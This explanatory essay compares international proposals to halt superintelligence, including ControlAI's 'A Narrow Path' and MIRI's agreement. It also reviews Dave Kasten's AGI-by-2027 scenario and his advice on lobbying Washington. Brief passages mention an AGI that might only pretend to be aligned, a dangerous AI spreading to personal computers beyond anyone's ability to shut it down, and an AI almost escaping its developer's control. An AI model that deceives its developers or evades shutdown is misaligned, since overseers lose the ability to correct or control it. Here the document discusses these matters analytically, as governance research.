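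"A Narrow Path" also opposes a ban by one country alone as a lasting answer. But it wants countries to adopt Phase 0 immediately, before the international bodies exist, so the first to act would restrict its own development while its rivals were still free to continue. A reviewer of *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems* (Giftson T, 2025), an entry in the Apart sprint, praised it for noticing that Phase 0 gives states too little incentive to join the treaty system. Phase 1 addresses this complaint through GUARD, but it offers only a promise of future discoveries, while a government that signed would give up something it could start building now.

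The earlier draft treaty committed its members to distributing the benefits of AI globally. The commenter who objected to the consortium also suspected that this commitment would make some key countries less likely to agree. The United States and China have the most to share and would expect the least in return. Docker worried instead that poorer members might not receive GUARD's most valuable inventions if GUARD considered them too dangerous to release.

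One reader of "A Narrow Path" suggested that GUARD raise money as companies do, by selling stock and subscriptions to its models. The reader thought this would win over the industry, make GUARD more productive and shorten the dangerous period of competition. Subscriptions are the better option, because customers would use the models over the internet without receiving the weights, and GUARD could cut off anyone who misused them. Members would also see some benefit early. Shareholders, however, would want GUARD to release products quickly, which is the commercial pressure the plan is trying to escape.

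States that signed might still cheat. Miotti cited the IAEA, the Biological Weapons Convention and the rejection of human cloning as evidence that countries can give up powerful technologies, but the history is less encouraging than he suggested. The Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty in 1972 and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for nearly two decades. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. The United States had no federal law against human cloning when Miotti gave the interview. These cases suggest that signatures alone do little to restrain states when they have a lot to gain. They do not show that an AI treaty would fail, and unlike the biological weapons treaty, the AI treaty would have inspectors.

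A government might also want to comply but have officials who do not. The commission would depend on national regulators for most of its daily work. In China those regulators answer to the Communist Party, and local officials have often protected companies that bring growth. During the anti-smog campaign that began in 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions until Beijing sent its own inspectors. IAEA inspectors already work in China's civil nuclear sector, so foreign inspections are possible there, but the commission would need access to the data centres themselves, not just a regulator's paperwork. Sanctions would also become less effective as China learned to make advanced chips without foreign suppliers.

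### MIRI's agreement and the tools for a halt

In November 2025, the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a stricter proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that stops the most advanced AI training. The MIRI team believes that building superintelligence with current techniques would cause human extinction, but its case does not require certainty about this. It also asks what governments should do if the chance were "only" 10 per cent, a figure many experts accept.

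| | *A Narrow Path* | MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Who must agree | All the major AI powers, with benefits to attract other countries | A coalition led by the United States and China |
| What is banned | Superintelligence and several kinds of dangerous system; training above 10^25 FLOP needs a licence | All training above 10^24 FLOP, and research that could lead towards superintelligence |
| How members check | Inspections, mutual monitoring and, later, controls built into chips | Chip tracking, declared data centres, and monitoring of training above 10^22 FLOP |
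| Largest site outside the system | About 100 H100 chips | 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025 |
| How long it lasts | At least 20 years | Until adequate safeguards exist, possibly decades |

The difference in permitted hardware greatly affects how long a secret project would take. Sixteen H100s running without interruption would take about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP and nearly 20 years to reach 10^25, ControlAI's licensing threshold. A site just under ControlAI's hardware limit could reach 10^25 in a little over three years. MIRI's coalition would therefore have far longer to discover a secret project before it reached 10^25 FLOP, but it would have to look for much smaller projects.

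MIRI would also restrict research, including work that could make the agreement harder to verify. This would address a gap in ControlAI's plan, which lets people keep searching for better methods, but it would also limit scientific freedom considerably. MIRI's team estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and hopes to keep the restrictions narrow enough that other fields are almost unaffected. That would be difficult, because an idea that makes training cheaper can come from ordinary mathematics or computer engineering.

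An agreement without an end date has a clear advantage, because nobody can know when the safety problem will be solved, and states should not resume development merely because 20 years have passed. But a fixed period is easier for a parliament to understand and approve, and ControlAI could ask governments to renew the agreement.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, MIRI researchers Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) examined what it would take to enforce several such plans, including ControlAI's. They found that all the plans depend on substantial control over computing power, whether by tracking chips, restricting their manufacture or monitoring data centres. Most would also need to stop companies from releasing dangerous models and thieves from stealing them.

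The researchers rated how ready each tool was. Governments could track chip shipments and periodically inspect data centres without new technology. Moving AI chips into a few declared sites would take significant effort, as would defining and banning research into better algorithms. Controls built into chips either had no working prototypes or still had important design questions to settle. These ratings support Miotti's advice to begin with inspectors, but they also mean the early commission would have to work without the tool he valued most.

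Barnett and colleagues proposed a simpler alternative, a worldwide halt to making new AI chips. Chip factories are large, fragile and few, so rival states could confirm by satellite that the factories had closed, without letting inspectors into each other's data centres. The halt would not affect existing chips, however, and the researchers expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow tenfold in two years. Another plan they reviewed, *Superintelligence Strategy*, relies on deterrence instead of a treaty. States would threaten to sabotage any rival project that came too close to a destabilising AI, which is worryingly close to the conflict Miotti hoped a treaty would prevent.

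They also considered what would happen if leaders acted only after AI had caused serious harm. Fear might then overcome most of the objections to a treaty, but enforcement would be much harder. Governments could switch off a dangerous system that was still confined to data centres. If it had spread to personal computers, Barnett and colleagues were unsure that anyone could shut it down. They listed several measures for further study, including cutting off parts of the electricity grid.

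## Kasten's AGI-by-2027 scenario and his work in Washington

Late in 2024, soon after *A Narrow Path* came out, Kasten wrote a story in which the plan fails. He wrote it at The Curve, an AI conference, during a 90-minute workshop in which participants imagined how AGI might arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo and three others led the workshop.

In *Dave Kasten's AGI-by-2027 vignette*, Kasten described his scenario as "very loosely held" and expected careful readers to find at least one thing in it that made no sense. He was exploring how AGI might arrive if it arrives soon, so the 2027 date is partly a premise. But he also called the story his default prediction, and he seems to take the date seriously. In *davekasten's shortform*, a collection of his brief LessWrong posts, he reported placing a large order for AGI by 2028 on Manifold, a prediction market.

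### How the scenario unfolds

In the scenario, the gains from larger training runs briefly slow down. AI companies respond by copying o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024 that reasons through a problem before answering. During 2025 and 2026, they use crude automated researchers to test many additions to their existing models at once. These tests take little of the computing time the companies need for training. The companies also make better use of their training data, generate more of it artificially and buy private collections.

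In Kasten's scenario, Anthropic builds AGI in early to mid-2027 and names it Shannon. OpenAI is about three months behind, Meta six months and Google nine to twelve. Kasten, a former McKinsey consultant on organisations, attributes Anthropic's lead to its culture. He says its staff have the "psychological safety" to make frightening decisions about whether to proceed, and make them slightly better and faster than their rivals. He notes that this kind of safety is different from AI safety.

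Anthropic tells the government and the public what it has built. It asks Shannon to list every way Shannon could have been misaligned (pursuing goals its developers never intended) that the staff had not thought of, and the list is worrying. The company must choose between selling Shannon's labour, which would quickly destroy jobs, and setting it to work on superintelligence. It devotes most of its capacity to research and releases the commercial uses slowly. At first, customers' tasks go into a sealed facility, and the answers come out only on paper, after inspection.

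The US government hires Shannon as an intelligence analyst. Anthropic knows how bad this would be if Shannon were only pretending to be aligned, but it fears a world war and thinks the government might nationalise the company if it refused. It uses part of its lead to study how to detect a misaligned AGI elsewhere, and gives its competitors safety methods it had kept secret. Meanwhile, Chinese spies steal enough from the American companies to build their own AGI.

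In Kasten's scenario, superintelligence does not arrive until about 2037 because it requires an enormous expansion of computing power, not because a treaty holds it back. Kasten thinks the delay would help keep the peace because it gives China time to catch up, so in 2029 Xi Jinping decides that it does not yet make sense to attack San Francisco with nuclear weapons. The economy grows explosively between AGI and superintelligence, but Kasten takes the scenario no further because he does not think anyone can predict how people would live through those years.

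### Forecasting the plan's failure

Kasten writes that states "just want to race" and that neither *A Narrow Path* nor anyone else's efforts dissuade them. He adds that he is predicting the default future, "not a better one". This is consistent with his having co-written the plan, since no plan would be needed if governments were going to stop by themselves. Similarly, Kokotajlo's team forecast a very fast arrival of superintelligence, and he has since presented *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Lawfare describes as a policy pathway to delaying it.

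The forecast does affect how people should divide their effort. If a ban is unlikely, some people who want one should also prepare for a race, for example by arranging in advance for companies to share safety methods, as Anthropic does in the story.

Kasten's account of why superintelligence takes so long helps the plan in one respect. Developers who must cover the landscape with data centres cannot easily hide them, and inspectors would have a decade to find them and shut them down. But everyone in the story believes that a much cheaper training run is possible in theory, and they build data centres because that is faster. A treaty that limited data centres would give them a strong reason to look for the cheaper method. Phase 0 would try to prevent all this earlier, with bans that would arguably cover Shannon itself.

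### The ten-year gap

Readers objected most to the decade between AGI and superintelligence. One could not see what would hold back a human-level system when companies had plenty of hardware and governments had reasons to race. This reader thought that enlarging the parts of a human brain that do mathematics would produce the cleverest person in history almost overnight, and asked why the same would not work for an AGI. *AI 2027*, the scenario Kokotajlo's team published the following year, is much closer to this view, with a misaligned superintelligence by the end of 2027.

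Another reader argued that "human-level" AGI would already be superintelligent, since no person is an expert in thousands of subjects and can draw on all that knowledge within seconds. This is right by the definition Kokotajlo gave the Senate in 2026, which leaves no gap between AGI and superintelligence. Kasten must have had something far more powerful in mind, but he did not define it.

A more sympathetic reader expected the gap to last about five years, if superintelligence means the ability to create new technologies in a day. This reader argued that each further improvement would take a much larger increase in computation, and that an AGI could not build better chips until it had better robots. Another reader doubted the early date and offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines.

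Kasten conceded that the gap was quite possibly "the wrongest part of the piece". He had added it as time ran out, partly to provoke debate, and had considered changing the date to "203X" before publishing. He defended the intuition by comparing it to a world with 1950s technology and far more countries than ours, only a few of which have nuclear weapons. To keep their monopoly, those few would have to use much of their nuclear material to destroy possible weapons sites in all the others. It would take them a long time to save enough for Project Orion, a design for a spacecraft driven by nuclear explosions. Similarly, the first owners of AGI might use so much of their computing power to suppress rivals that little was left for superintelligence.

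The analogy does not explain the delay in the story. In the story, Anthropic spends only a small share of its research on detecting dangerous rivals, and superintelligence is late because of the hardware it needs. The analogy also requires a great many potential competitors, while the story has four American companies and China.

A better defence would be that automated research speeds up progress less than most people expect. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but found it less clear how much this automation would accelerate AI capabilities. Ten years is possible if the acceleration is weak and chips remain scarce, but Kasten's critics are probably right if the acceleration is strong.

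### The scenario in December 2026

The early part of the story has held up well. Other companies did copy o1's approach, and they now use AI for a growing share of their research. Anthropic is ahead on some important measures, including the Remote Labor Index, in which AI agents attempt real freelance projects and human judges decide whether the work is at least as good as a professional's. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported scores of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

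The cautious release of Shannon also has a partial precedent. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, and they used it to secure their software. Two months later the company released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards. In Kasten's story the company decides who gets access to Shannon, whereas Leicht's *Locked Down* describes American officials taking part in such decisions by limiting frontier models to groups of trusted partners.

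Kasten's scenario does not have AGI arriving until mid-2027. By his definition it has not arrived yet, because Fable 5.2 still falls short of a professional on most of the index's freelance projects. But the best agent scored only 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, and after such a steep rise in 13 months, mid-2027 no longer seems far-fetched. It is also too early to judge the scenario's predictions about the theft of an AGI, Xi's decision in 2029 or the arrival of superintelligence in 2037.

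Kasten predicted that nobody would persuade states to stop, and so far nobody has, though politicians are more interested than his story implies. Besides the British bill, there is the "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act", which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) condemned it as one of the most radical interventions ever proposed in American legislation.

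### The companies' proposals to slow down

Kasten did not foresee that the leading companies would offer to slow down before anyone had built AGI. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into AI capabilities, a use that *A Narrow Path* would permanently forbid in most cases.

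The delay will probably achieve little by itself. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, presumably in part because Anthropic's smaller experiments and its competitors' work continue. Yet in Kasten's scenario, where Anthropic leads OpenAI by three months, a six-week delay would use up half of that lead.

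A limit that applied to every company would avoid this problem. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that the companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limit would rise over time, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each level. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

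They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Using it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results and can become more capable without predicting text any better. Phase 2 of *A Narrow Path* was meant to produce a better measure.

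Both proposals are voluntary, and neither includes a 20-year ban or international inspectors. But they make it easier for a government to ask for more, because a company that has called for limits will find it harder to argue that limits are impossible.

### Persuading Washington

Most of Kasten's advice on Washington is in short LessWrong posts, many of them undated. Much of it concerns what national-security officials already believe. Kasten wrote that people outside Washington underestimate how common it is there to assume that China negotiates in bad faith and will want a war with America in 2027 or later. He was reporting this belief, not endorsing it. One commenter objected that China wants to control Taiwan and the South China Sea without American interference, which is different from wanting to fight a nuclear power. Kasten accepted that many people would put it that way but kept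 his own wording.

On either wording, an advocate who opens with a treaty will face officials who expect China to cheat, so inspections need to come early in the argument. Another LessWrong commenter advised foreign groups in particular to talk about American interests instead of what would be best for humanity. *A Narrow Path* strongly emphasizes humanity's interests, so ControlAI will need to recast some of its case around American ones.

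Kasten also found it odd that people in AI policy avoid discussing military force, since American officials have said that a physical attack can be an acceptable response to some cyberattacks. He did not want anyone to choose force lightly, but thought the real gaffe in Washington would be to call AI a major threat and then rule out any military response. Another commenter attributed this caution to the ridicule Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, received for raising the idea in *Time*. Kasten's point may help with defence officials, but an advocate seeking Chinese cooperation would have to make it very carefully.

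He thought the attitudes might differ because many security officials began their careers under the threat of nuclear war, and so came to terms much earlier than most AI safety researchers with the possibility that everyone could die. For a sense of how such people think, he recommended Vernor Vinge's novel *Rainbows End*.

Concern about catastrophe may also depend on rank. At a Washington think-tank event, Kasten noticed that most guests worried about AI's near-term harms, while the most senior seemed much more concerned about catastrophe. Readers suggested that junior people lack the standing to raise enormous problems, or that powerful people are better protected from everyday ones. Kasten found both explanations plausible. One evening is weak evidence, and *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, written after the release of Claude Fable 5, gives a less encouraging account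 of policymakers. Its author, who runs a think tank and acknowledges an interest in the matter, thinks policymakers have begun to pay attention but still worry about the wrong risks.

Kasten wants advocates to say "mass casualty event" instead of "warning shot" when they mean an event that could kill many people. He agreed with a commenter that some warning shots would kill nobody, such as an AI almost escaping its developer's control. Kasten's term is plainer, and better when deaths are likely. Miotti was still using "warning shot" in *Time* in September 2026.

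Another reader thought mass unemployment would move politicians more than any argument about extinction. Kasten said he found this more persuasive than he once had. To most people, losing a job means losing the ability to feed and protect their families, which he called "an apocalypse in microcosm", and they need no theory to understand it. The risk for ControlAI is that a politician who acts on unemployment may choose retraining or income support, neither of which would stop superintelligence.

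Getting a meeting is easier than many people assume, and Kasten advises emailing a congressional office to ask for one. When the White House requested ideas for its AI plan in 2025, he urged LessWrong readers to respond, because officials would read the comments and a large number of them usually has some influence. Holding an official's attention is harder. *The Center for AI Policy has shut down*, a former member's account of the advocacy group's closure, cites an estimate that the average congressional staffer has only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. The group held more than 400 meetings with staffers in two years and got its edits into three draft bills, but according to the account, nobody really knows how much difference it made.

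One reader of Kasten's appeal was unsure whether advocates should tell governments about AGI, because officials who grasped its power might decide to build it first and promise to be careful later, or use it to create a permanent dictatorship. The reply was that governments are already enthusiastic about AI and are doing most of what someone trying to speed it up would want, so explaining the danger adds relatively little risk. This seems right for 2026, when AI is a prominent issue in American politics, but the argument depends on officials hearing about the danger as well as the power.

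Kasten thinks the government might lose time at first if it did decide to build AGI itself. Merging private companies into a new Manhattan Project could take six months to a year, longer than Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in his scenario. He sees a stronger role for government in testing. Officials can compare models from several companies and use classified intelligence, for example to check whether a model can design part of a nuclear weapon. ControlAI's proposed regulator would be separate from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, so it would have to arrange to get classified intelligence from them.

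Kasten pointed to resigning in protest, an old Washington custom, as an option for company employees who want to raise an alarm. He cited a *New Yorker* report on the officials who decide whether to reveal foreign interference in elections. The chair of their expert group said the job goes to a career civil servant who is old enough to retire and can therefore quit if leaders ignore the group's advice. Kasten also suggested that Congress subpoena people who had resigned from OpenAI. His understanding was that a confidentiality agreement does not override a subpoena, though he added that he is not a lawyer.

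### Palisade Research

In another post, Kasten advertised jobs at ControlAI, writing "We're hiring", so ControlAI is almost certainly the British nonprofit in his biography. He now works in Washington as head of policy at Palisade Research, which studies AI hacking and human control of advanced models.

There is little public record of his work in Washington. In a December 2025 fundraising appeal, Palisade Research (2025) said it would continue to brief policymakers on AI risk and had about seven months of funding left. A commenter on *The Center for AI Policy has shut down* praised Palisade for employing the "competent Dave Kasten" as an advocate. Neither source names an official he has briefed or a bill he has changed.
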